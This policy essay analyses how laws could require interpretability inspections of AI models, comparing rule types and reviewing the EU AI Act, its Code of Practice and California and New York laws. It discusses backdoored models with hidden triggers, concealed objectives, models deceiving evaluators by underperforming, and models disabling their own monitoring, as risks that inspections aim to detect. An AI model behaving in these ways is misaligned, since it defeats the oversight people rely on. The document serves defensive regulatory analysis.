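# Performance-based and prescriptive rules for AI interpretability

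## Four kinds of rule, and what interpretability tools report

Interpretability researchers study an AI model's internal computations, as well as its inputs and outputs, to find out what the model represents and why it acts as it does. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a vast array of numbers set by training. Its developer can read every one of them and still not know how the model will behave in an untested situation. Interpretability researchers are working on this problem, and a government that wants developers to look inside their models must decide how to word the requirement.

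Suppose that the worry is a hidden trigger: a phrase or pattern in the input that switches a model from ordinary to harmful behaviour, and that normal testing may never happen to include. The regulator could order the developer to do any of these things:

- run technique X on the model;
- show that its inspections find 90% of hidden triggers;
- keep an inspection plan and follow it;
- answer for any harm that the model causes.

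A developer could obey any one of these orders and break the other three. The state would also have to enforce each one differently. An official can confirm from a log file that technique X ran, but checking the 90% figure requires a test. The plan has to be reviewed by someone who can tell a good plan from a bad one. A court can impose liability only after a harm has occurred.

### The grid

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules along two dimensions. It is a chapter of a 2018 US National Academies report on safety rules for high-hazard industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling. The chapter adapts earlier work by Cary Coglianese, a University of Pennsylvania law professor who sat on the report's committee.

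Rules can be classified along two dimensions. The first is whether a rule requires an action (a means) or a result (an end). The second is how close the requirement comes to the problem that prompted the rule. A "micro" rule addresses a single contributor to that problem, and a "macro" rule addresses the problem itself. In American car regulation, the federal safety standards are micro rules because they deal separately with lighting, braking and stability, which are only some of the many factors in road deaths. The fuel-economy rules are macro rules. They set an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and leave weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the manufacturer.

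| Wording of the duty | Place in the grid | Usual name | Example from other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run technique X | Micro-means | Prescriptive rule (also design standard or means standard) | Install a particular type of valve |
| Show that you find 90% of hidden triggers | Micro-ends | Performance-based rule (also outcome standard) | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
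| Keep and follow an inspection plan | Macro-means | Management-based rule | Set up and run a safety management programme |
| Answer for any harm | Macro-ends | General duty | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards |

Prescriptive rules are easy to follow and check, but they address the harm only indirectly, and they hold firms to the named device even after a better one appears. Performance-based rules leave room for invention but depend on a measurement that may be expensive or unreliable. Management-based rules can work where nobody can measure the result directly, if both the agency and the firm employ people who can judge a risk analysis. A general duty targets the harm itself and is enforced afterwards through penalties or liability. The National Academies doubt that this alone is enough in hazardous industries, because firms may believe that no accident will happen, bankruptcy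 limits what they can lose, and a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late.

Some officials use "performance-based" for rules that require a management programme, because such rules leave the technical choices to the firm. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a presentation to two US pipeline-safety committees, Coglianese (2019) called this labelling inconsistent and misleading. A management-based rule still requires the firm to plan, document and review, and the firm may not substitute some other activity. An AI bill that its drafters call performance-based may therefore leave the method to the developer without stating a required result, so it is worth checking whether the bill states one.

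Disclosure is not one of the four kinds of rule. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify it by purpose. If the legislature wants the public to have the information, disclosure is itself the goal, and the law can prescribe a format or require that the information reach people. If the purpose is to make managers face their own firm's risks, a disclosure duty is a basic management-based rule. An order to publish the findings of an interpretability inspection could have either purpose.

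### Where the categories run together

The best-known illustration is the First Circuit's decision in *Wood v. General Motors Corp* (1988). Patricia Wood was riding in a 1976 Chevrolet Blazer without a seat belt when it hit a tree, and her injuries left her quadriplegic. She argued that the car was defective because it lacked air bags. The federal standard let manufacturers of such vehicles choose among three arrangements, one of which was lap and shoulder belts with a warning system, and the court held that her claim would in effect impose a conflicting state standard. The judges also remarked that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule requiring headlights. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) quotes this remark and replies that infrared equipment may one day do the job more cheaply than lamps.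 A car with that equipment but no headlights would then satisfy the first rule and violate the second.

While only one way of complying exists, a performance standard and a prescriptive rule require the same thing. The White House Office of Management and Budget has called it misleading to describe a standard as a performance standard in that situation, as Lori Bennear and Coglianese recount in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. If only one technique can find 90% of hidden triggers, a rule that requires finding 90% of them requires that technique, even if the statute calls it a performance standard.

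A prescriptive rule can also become partly performance-based. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, a report on a workshop of regulators and scholars, describe equivalency clauses, which let a firm opt out of a prescribed technology by showing that another method does as well. A related device is the safe harbour, a listed method that the regulator accepts as sufficient for compliance while still allowing others. A rule such as "Run technique X, or show that your own method finds as much" belongs partly to two cells of the grid.

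Rules that set a result can specify it loosely or tightly. In an example from the same workshop, a railway rule may require that trackside vegetation not become a fire hazard, or that it stay at least three feet from the track. The first version leaves far more to the judgement of the railway and the inspector. A similarly loose rule for AI would require "an inspection adequate to reveal concealed defects".

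Montgomery and colleagues, following the economist David Hemenway, divide a workable performance-based rule into three parts: a requirement in words, a numerical criterion, and a test. For hidden triggers, the requirement might be that inspections find them, and the criterion might be 90%. Designing the test takes the most work. Somebody must decide which models the inspectors will face, how well the triggers will be hidden, and how much time and computing power the inspectors may use. If the regulator specifies all of this in enough detail, the test protocol itself becomes prescriptive. Participants in the 2002 workshop made this point about nuclear plants, where a broad safety target can come with strict rules on how the operator must build its computer simulation.

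### A test for choosing

Coglianese and Lazer start with a simple model in which a firm plans, acts, and then produces outputs, some of them harmful. Management-based rules intervene in the planning, prescriptive rules in the acting, and performance-based rules at the output. If government could discover and enforce everything at no cost, all three would work equally well, because it could write an endlessly detailed technical rule, charge firms exactly for each harm, or understand every plan perfectly. The choice matters because gathering information is expensive, and because firms usually know better than officials how to reduce the harm but have little reason to use or reveal what they know.

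Two facts determine which kind of rule is practical. The first is how much it costs the government to measure the output it cares about, or a proxy that tracks the output closely. For carbon dioxide, the regulator needs no detector because it can calculate emissions from the fuel used. Where measurement is cheap, the regulator can require specific results.

The other fact is how alike the regulated firms are. Coglianese and Lazer count firms as alike when most of them operate in similar ways at a given moment and their technology stays fairly stable over time. Officials can then find a good technique once and prescribe it to everyone. If measurement is also cheap, either kind of rule can work, though Coglianese and Lazer expect rules about results to cost less, since each firm can look for its cheapest way of complying.

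They see a strong theoretical reason to require management in the hard case, where nobody can measure an industry's output cheaply and its firms differ or change quickly. Meat processing is one of their examples. American inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require processors to identify their own hazards and the points at which they would control them.

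This is a test of what is feasible, all else being equal. Coglianese and Lazer themselves say that good management might work better than the available technology even in a uniform industry, and that management-based rules will deliver their potential gains only if the regulator can make firms take the public's goals seriously in their plans. The general preference for rules that set results also has little data behind it. Bennear and Coglianese knew of no systematic study that compared uniform performance standards with prescribed means for the same problem, although US presidents have told agencies since the early 1990s to prefer performance standards where feasible.

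In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this way of thinking to general-purpose AI and arrive at management-based rules by elimination. They reject uniform prescription as unworkable because one model serves a great many functions, and they expect performance standards and liability to be weak because monitoring is hard.

Their argument is about what people do with models, however, and inspecting a model's internals is a narrower activity. Only a few firms build the largest language models, and they use broadly similar methods, so the models are fairly alike. They are less stable over time, and a technique that suits this year's models may fit the next generation badly. On this half of the test, the case for a prescriptive rule is therefore stronger than the variety of AI uses would suggest, but it needs to be reassessed often. The other half, measurement, has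 no single answer because "the outcome" can refer to two different things.

### Two outcomes that are easily confused

Performance can mean how the AI model behaves, including whether it contains a hidden trigger and whether it does harm in use, or how well the inspection works, which is whether it finds a trigger when one is there. Good performance on one doesn't guarantee good performance on the other. A model may be harmless even though its developer's inspection is worthless. A developer with an excellent inspection may also find a trigger, file the report and release the model anyway.

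The National Academies classify inspecting equipment at set intervals, and making required observations or measurements, as means. On that view any duty to inspect is a means, since nobody wants inspections for their own sake. The 90% rule counts as an end only because it sets a result for the inspection and leaves the technique open. Demonstrated detection is the end that the technique serves, but it is still only a means of preventing harm.

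A good detection score prevents harm only if the model's defect is one of the failure types that the rule specifies for inspections to find, the developer acts on the finding, and the repair works. A detection rule ensures none of these. Coglianese and colleagues treat the distance between a rule's target and its ultimate objective as one of the main ways in which performance standards differ. For example, a rule may limit a factory's discharges when the objective is clean water, or regulate engine power when the objective is to prevent injuries in air crashes.

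The result of Coglianese and Lazer's test also depends on which outcome the regulator chooses. Grave harm from an AI model would, one hopes, be rare, and Coglianese and colleagues report the view that performance against rare catastrophes cannot be measured directly, so regulators must rely on prediction. The test therefore favours management-based rules when the outcome is harm. When the outcome is detection, the test allows a rule about results, because an examiner can give inspectors a set of models, some with triggers and some without, and count the correct answers. People who seem to disagree about whether AI safety is measurable may have different outcomes in mind.

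A rule about a model's behaviour gives a developer no reason to look inside the model if outside testing will satisfy the regulator. Even a detection rule leaves the developer free to use a method that never examines the internals, and developers may well do so. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and further training often did better than interpretability methods at steering what a language model writes. Steering is not detection, but the result is a reason not to assume that interpretability methods always work better. The argument for looking inside is strongest for defects that outside testing tends to miss, most obviously hidden triggers. Orgad and colleagues question whether outside testing could ever be enough to audit for such triggers.

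### What the tools take in and what comes out

The common tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes as it turns an input into an output. Activations change with each input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to both. An outside inspector can therefore do little with a proprietary model unless the developer cooperates.

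A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. The researcher collects labelled inputs, such as statements marked true or false, and records the list of activations *h* that each one produces at some layer. The researcher then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe is accurate on new examples, that layer contains information about truth in a form that a simple classifier can extract. This accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information. The method also needs labelled examples of what the researcher is looking for, so it is hard to use for finding a trigger that nobody has seen.

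A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here each *d* is a dictionary entry, usually called a feature, and each *f* is its strength on the given input. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero, and the researcher gets a short list of active features for each input. A person or another AI model then looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and proposes a label such as "legal language". The label is an interpretation and may be wrong. The reconstruction is approximate, so the dictionary does not capture everything the model computes. A rare trigger may have no entry if nothing in the autoencoder's training text activated it.

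In a *circuit analysis*, the researcher chooses a narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and runs the model on pairs of inputs that differ in one relevant detail. The researcher then intervenes many times, swapping or deleting activations in one part of the model at a time to see whether the answer changes. The result is a diagram of the parts and connections that produce the behaviour on those inputs. Orgad and colleagues observe that many studies of this general kind look only at the prediction of a single next token (a word or piece of a word), whereas models in use write at length. They add that learning that two particular layers interact gives little help to a developer looking for a fault. Hidden triggers are also a problem for this method, because the researcher has to have seen a behaviour before tracing it.

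None of these tools can certify that a defect is absent. Other researchers can check a positive finding on the particular inputs, layers and concepts it concerns, but a negative finding is much weaker evidence. If a probe for deception gives low scores, the model may have no deceptive tendency, or it may represent deception at a different layer, in a form the probe cannot read, or only on inputs that nobody tried. To certify absence, an inspector would have to show that the search covered every input that matters and every form in which the model could store the defect, and none of these three methods provides that coverage.

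A regulator also cannot look up how good a given technique is. Other branches of machine learning developed around shared benchmarks on which a new method had to show an improvement. Orgad and colleagues judge that interpretability still lacks agreed standards of success, though they see recent benchmarks as a start.

### Measuring an inspection

Instead of a certificate, an inspector can offer two numbers that record how often the inspection is right. The *detection rate* is the share of defective models in which the inspection finds the defect. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound models in which it reports a defect. Both are needed because an inspector who reports a defect in every model has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

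Even the pair does not settle how far to trust a clean report. That depends also on how common the defect is. Write *d* for the detection rate, *a* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for the share of all models that have the defect. Among the models that pass the inspection, the share that are defective all the same is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

If an inspection has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 100 of the 1,000 models it tests have a hidden trigger, it catches 90 and misses 10. It also clears 855 of the 900 sound models, so about 1.2% of the models that pass have a trigger. If only 10 of the 1,000 have one, a pass is more reassuring, because only about one in 940 passed models is defective. But an alarm is much less informative, because about 50 alarms are false and only 9 are real. For the largest AI models, nobody knows *p*, the share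 that are defective, and a regulator will not soon learn it from experience because there are few developers and few releases.

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing beforehand which models are defective. No such list exists for defects that arise by accident in training and then stay hidden, so researchers create defective models themselves. A *planted-failure model*, often called a model organism in the research literature, is a model deliberately trained to have a known defect, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. An examiner can mix planted-failure models with sound ones, ask inspectors to identify the defective models without telling them which they are, and score their answers. The examiner can use statistics to decide how many models to include, but whatever the number, the detection rate measures only success against the failure types in the test,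 planted in the ways the examiner thought of.

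## What current law asks about the inside of AI models

European Union law includes several duties related to how well people can understand an AI system. None of those described below specifies an interpretability technique or a detection rate. Most require a company to provide information, keep records or follow a process, and a company could comply with nearly all of them without examining a model's activations.

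The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A high-risk system is one with a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants or acting as a safety component in a medical device. A general-purpose model is one that companies can build many products on, such as a large language model. The Act itself spells out the duties for high-risk systems, while a Code of Practice supplies most of the detail for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or a hospital, the deployer.

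### Making outputs understandable

The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online text that includes the July 2026 amendments, requires providers to make the operation of a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The article specifies this result and lets the provider choose the means, but it lacks the numerical criterion and the test that a workable performance-based rule also needs. It requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", and what is appropriate depends on the provider's and deployer's other duties.

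Suppose two providers sell hospitals systems that flag suspicious scans. One supplies a heat map of the parts of each image that most affected the score. The other supplies two pages of plain text on what the score means and when to distrust it. Both could claim to comply, and an official would have no figure to show that either had fallen short. The article contains no measurable test, such as requiring a group of radiologists to interpret 90 out of 100 outputs correctly.

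The article requires the instructions for use to report the level of accuracy that the provider tested and the metrics. The provider must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and give deployers information for interpreting that output, but these two requirements hold only "where applicable". The provider of a system with no explanatory features might argue that it has nothing to report on explanation.

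*Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the Act, recommends explainability techniques as a way to meet several of these clauses. Many of these techniques work by varying a system's inputs and observing how the outputs change, so even a provider that follows this advice may never examine the model's internals.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to deliver a system in such a way that the people supervising it while it runs can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, resist the habit of trusting it automatically, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what to take into account. It therefore requires a state of mind in the supervisor, but again sets no measure for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight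 Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) is about the problem of checking it.

The legislators were willing to prescribe specific methods in parts of Article 14, though they named none for interpretability. When a system for remote biometric identification reports a match, the deployer may not act on it until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is legally considered disproportionate. An inspector can check compliance from the deployer's records. The rule on stopping a system is a hybrid, since it names a "stop" button but allows any similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt.

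Some laws also require explanations for the individuals affected by a decision. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, and the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) guarantees people information on automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them and that they consider harmful. The deployer must explain what part the system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank might answer that software scored the application, that a loan officer relied on the score, and that high existing debts were the deciding factor. It could give this answer without any access to the model's activations. The answer would help the applicant contest the decision, but it would not help a regulator find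 hidden triggers in the model.

### The technical file

Providers of high-risk systems must also compile technical documentation, which national authorities and certification bodies use to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must include, and two of its points are closely related to interpretability.

Point 2(b) requires the design specifications: the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system "is designed to optimise for", and how much its various parameters matter. The last item could be read as covering the model's internals. A provider can give that information in a table for a simple scoring formula with ten weights, but in a large neural network "parameters" normally means the billions of weights, and nobody can say what each one contributes. A provider would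 presumably describe the main inputs or design settings instead, and the annex does not specify whether that is enough.

The words "designed to" limit the point further because they refer only to what the developer intended. A model with a concealed objective has, by definition, learned something its developer did not intend or does not know about, so the developer could describe the design truthfully and the file would still omit the defect.

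Point 2(e) requires the provider to assess the human oversight measures that the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. The provider must record this assessment, but it decides which measures are needed. In the grid of rules, both points are management-based duties with prescribed headings. An official can easily see whether a heading is missing, but needs expertise and probably access to the system to judge whether the text under it is correct.

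Point 2(g) also requires test procedures, metrics, and dated and signed test reports, and point 4 requires an explanation of why the chosen performance metrics suit the system. If a provider measured how well people interpret its outputs, the results would clearly fit in the file, but the annex does not require that measurement.

### How a standard could supply the missing detail

The gaps in Article 13 are partly deliberate, because EU product law usually states a broad requirement and leaves the technical details to standards. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations to write a standard, which becomes a harmonised standard once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows it, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is known as a presumption of conformity. A provider may take another route,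 but under point 7 of Annex IV it must then describe in detail how it has met each requirement.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act's rules for products such as medical devices. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may now use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems, including Articles 13 and 14. If a future standard on transparency listed two accepted explanation methods, a manufacturer with a better third method might have to pay for an outside assessment to use it. Article 13 would still require a result rather than a particular method, but manufacturers would have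 a strong reason to treat the listed methods as compulsory.

A standard could instead complete the performance-based rule by setting a test, with a pass mark, of whether deployers interpret outputs correctly. The approach the European standards take matters more than the wording of Article 13, and the standards are late. The legislators cited this delay and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026. The duties, including Articles 13 and 14 and the technical file, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

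Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling identical ones.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone could use the right before December 2027.

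ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes approaches to explaining machine-learning systems and gives guidance on which approaches suit which purposes. It is closer to a catalogue than to a rule with a pass mark. It is not a harmonised European standard, so a provider gains no presumption of conformity by following it.

### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

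The duties above concern products and the people who use them. Hidden triggers and concealed objectives in the largest models fall mainly under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Signing is voluntary. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, builds the chapter around a management-based duty. Each signatory writes a safety framework, identifies and analyses its model's risks, decides whether they are acceptable, reduces them if they are not, and reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

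Signing a code of practice gives developers less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. The European Union states in the Omnibus that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The drafters used several kinds of rule within the management duty. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and gives examples of methods, including question sets, simulated attacks by testers, and model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted failures. An examiner would need a model organism to measure how often inspections detect failures, but the Code does not require signatories to use one or to report that rate.

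The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice, so the duty changes as research advances. If researchers showed that a certain probe reliably finds hidden triggers that outside testing misses, the AI Office could argue that signatories had to use it, even without an amendment to the Code. At present, a developer could reasonably reply that it is hard to say which interpretability method is at the forefront without agreed standards of success. The Code's recitals also accept a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

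Measure 4.1 looks more like a performance standard. For each systemic risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers and say how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. However, the signatory sets the tiers itself. It must define them by the model's capabilities and may also use the model's propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways.

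Every signatory must consider four risks: loss of human control over a model, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A developer might set a risk tier for loss of control at the point where a model can disable its own monitoring software. Two models with that skill would then fall into the same tier, even if only one had a hidden aim of using it. Outside testing can often establish the skill, whereas interpretability researchers hope to find the aim. Evidence of such an aim would still count, because signatories must take all the information from their risk analysis into account before they proceed, but the tiers give them no particular reason to look for it.

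The drafters were much more specific about computer security. Under Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4, signatories protect stored model parameters with at least 256-bit encryption, keep a register of every device that holds them, and check the backgrounds of staff who can reach them. Each listed measure has an objective, such as preventing unauthorised access. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to the AI Office. This is the kind of equivalency clause that Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe. Encryption is a mature technique with settled measures of strength, so the drafters could name it with some confidence, but they had no comparable list of techniques for inspecting a model's internals.

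The word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter, but several provisions come close to it:

- Appendix 1 includes a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk that signatories consider.
- Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming. The methods it suggests, such as further training and different prompts, work from the outside.
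- The glossary mentions "transparency-increasing techniques" as one way to make an evaluation sound. Its example is the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, provided that this reflects what is happening inside.
- Measure 7.5 gives a loss of legibility in that written reasoning as an example of something to report to the AI Office.

A model's written reasoning is an output. Reading it may be very useful, but it is not a study of the model's internal computations, and the reasoning could misrepresent them.

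Appendix 3.4 goes further than any of these provisions. Evaluation teams must receive adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, its gradients (which show how small changes to its numbers would alter the result) and its logits (the raw scores used to select the next token). Outside evaluators are entitled to adequate access on the same terms, which addresses their dependence on the developer's cooperation. The appendix also calls for enough time and computing power, and suggests that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. But the duty is only to equip the evaluators, so a team that received the activations and never analysed them would not breach it. A developer could also argue that access to the activations was not appropriate for a particular evaluation, or that it endangered the model's security.

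If a team does use interpretability, the results can reach the regulator. Signatories must give the AI Office every evaluation result relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, explain how they ran and scored the evaluation, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. A developer that reports "our probes found no sign of deception" should therefore also give some account of its method. The Code does not require the developer to report how often the same probes miss deception in models known to be deceptive, and without that figure the AI Office cannot tell how reassuring the claim is.

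The Omnibus lets the AI Office order companies to provide access to, and explanations of, the AI systems it supervises directly. These include many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. The AI Office may appoint independent experts to help. Such an order could in principle lead to a close look at a model's internals, but the Omnibus does not specify how deep the access or explanation must go.

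### What California and New York require developers to publish

The two best-known American state laws on advanced AI put more weight on publication than the EU Code does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors, secures its unreleased models, and manages the danger that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Under the EU Code, developers send the full framework and model report to the AI Office but publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

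New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's model by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. Neither state tells developers which inspection methods to use. California's list of topics does not include interpretability, so a developer that never inspects its models' internals has no specific duty to disclose or defend the omission.

SB 53 can still turn a voluntary technique into a legal duty, because a developer faces civil penalties if it does not comply with its own published framework. A developer that promises to run a certain interpretability inspection before every release must do so until it revises the framework and publishes its reasons. A vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to write only that it "uses a range of methods, which may include interpretability".

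## The case for requiring named techniques, and how stable their findings are

A developer that writes its own inspection plan can promise very little. A prescriptive rule removes that freedom. For example, a law could require that before releasing a large model, the developer train a probe for deception on the activations of specified layers using a public set of labelled statements, run the probe on a public set of test conversations, and file the scores.

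An official could check compliance without understanding the model, since a technician could rerun the developer's script and compare the scores. This would help an agency that struggles to hire specialists. The developer would also benefit, because under the probe rule it could budget for the work, finish it and know that it had complied. Under the EU AI Act's demand for "appropriate" transparency, it cannot be sure when it has done enough.

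Requiring a named technique would matter most for developers that would otherwise do no interpretability work. A company with an interpretability team may well run similar inspections already, but a rival without one can skip them and release its model sooner. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's SB 53 clearly prevents this. The requirement would hold both companies to the same minimum.

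Requiring a named technique would also help a regulator compare models. If one developer reports that its probe flagged 2% of conversations, and another reports that its sparse autoencoder showed nothing of concern, nobody can tell which model is more worrying. If both follow the same procedure on the same conversations, the regulator at least has two answers to the same question, and can track the results across model generations. The comparison would still be imperfect, because each developer has to train a separate probe on its own model's activations.

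The case for prescriptive rules is strongest where nobody can measure the outcome. No one knows how many released models have concealed objectives that arose by accident, so a regulator cannot check whether developers find 90% of them, but it can still require a precaution. Hospitals require surgeons to wash their hands although nobody can say which infections a particular wash prevented. A prescriptive rule still needs evidence that the action works, just as someone first had to show that hand-washing reduces infection, but the regulator can gather that evidence once for the whole industry.

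Most of these arguments assume that a technique's name refers to one procedure, and that the procedure gives much the same results whoever runs it.

### Who wants more specific methods

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose a scheme for grading countries' AI policies from 1 to 5 on a long list of points. A 1 means that a search found no relevant provision, and a 5 requires a detailed provision that specifies, where relevant, who must act and by what procedure. On explainability, a country earns higher marks for clear guidelines on methods. The scheme favors specific guidance but does not demand a legal mandate, since it treats a policy's detail and its legal force separately. Prabhakar and colleagues state that they grade written policy and do not estimate its results. A government could therefore raise its mark by publishing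 a list of recommended techniques before anyone had shown that they work.

Some interpretability researchers also want standard procedures so that findings can be compared. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, of how small neural networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The studies reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third team later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare the results directly. A hospital or regulator that had relied on either study would have had no way of knowing that it was only partly right.

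Lan and colleagues call for shared guidelines that an auditor could apply to any such study. An auditor might ask whether the researchers ran their method on a randomised model, where it ought to find nothing, or whether they intervened on the model instead of relying on a correlation. These guidelines prescribe checks but leave the choice of technique open. Lan and colleagues want them to be minimal and easy to revise, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They also say that nobody should trust an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice, so their proposal is far from a list that a legislature could enact now.

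### One technique, thousands of defensible settings

The two conflicting studies are only one example. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried to measure how often two competent analysts would reach such conflicting results if they examined the same model with the same tool but chose different reasonable settings.

The model was GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent an email to", where the right answer is "Anna". The technique was circuit discovery, an automated form of circuit analysis. The software estimates how much each of the model's 32,491 internal connections contributes to the answer and keeps the most important ones, which form the circuit.

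An analyst using this software must make seven choices. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and publicly committed to his plan before the main run, which makes it harder to suspect him of picking the analysis to get a dramatic result.

| Choice | What the analyst decides | Options | Pairs that still disagree if everyone makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
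| Ablation | What signal replaces a connection that the software removes | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | What quantity the software uses to rank connections | 7, of which 6 ran | 70.2% |
| Threshold | Where to set the cut-off that determines circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corruption | How to alter the sentence for the comparison run | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | Which form of the test sentences to use | 2 | 72.3% |
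| Seed | Which random sample of sentences to use | 5 | 73.1% |

The plan contained 18,480 combinations of settings. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time because of an error in the published software, and Mahale did not fix the error because the software was itself being tested. That left 15,840 combinations. The analysis found no circuit that met the threshold in 8,279 of them and found one in each of the other 7,561.

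A fixed piece of code then turned each circuit into the kind of short statement a company might put in the technical file required by the AI Act, although the Act does not require circuits. Each of the nine possible statements described where in the model the circuit was concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it was spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). The most common, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations, and "late layers, sparse" came from another 28.5%. An official who received both would have contradictory accounts of where the same model does the same job.

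### Measuring disagreement

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two combinations of settings chosen at random lead to different statements. Suppose ten analysts examine a model. Four of them file statement A, three file B, two file C and one files D. Ten analysts make 45 pairs. The four who filed A make 6 agreeing pairs, the three who filed B make 3, and the two who filed C make 1. So 10 pairs agree and 35 disagree, and the flip rate is 35/45, or 78%. The general formula is

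*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)],

where *N* is the number of analysts, *n* is the number who filed a given statement, and the sum runs over all the statements.

For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. With nine possible statements, the maximum is about 89%, reached if all nine are equally common. Simpler statements flipped less often, but still too often to rely on. A version meant for a person affected by an automated decision had only two possible forms and still differed in 39.5% of pairs.

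Mahale also proposes a pass mark, which he calls filability. A statement may be filed officially only if at least 1 − α of the defensible settings give the most common answer, where α is the regulator's tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the settings must give the same answer. The ten analysts above fail because only 40% of them filed the most common statement. If nine of the ten had filed A, they would pass at a tolerance of 10% or 20% but fail at 5%. The GPT-2 statements fail at all three tolerances because the most common one accounts for only 41.1% of the settings.

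The pass mark is more lenient than it sounds. If eight analysts file A and two file B, they pass at a tolerance of 20%, even though 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts disagree, a flip rate of 36%.

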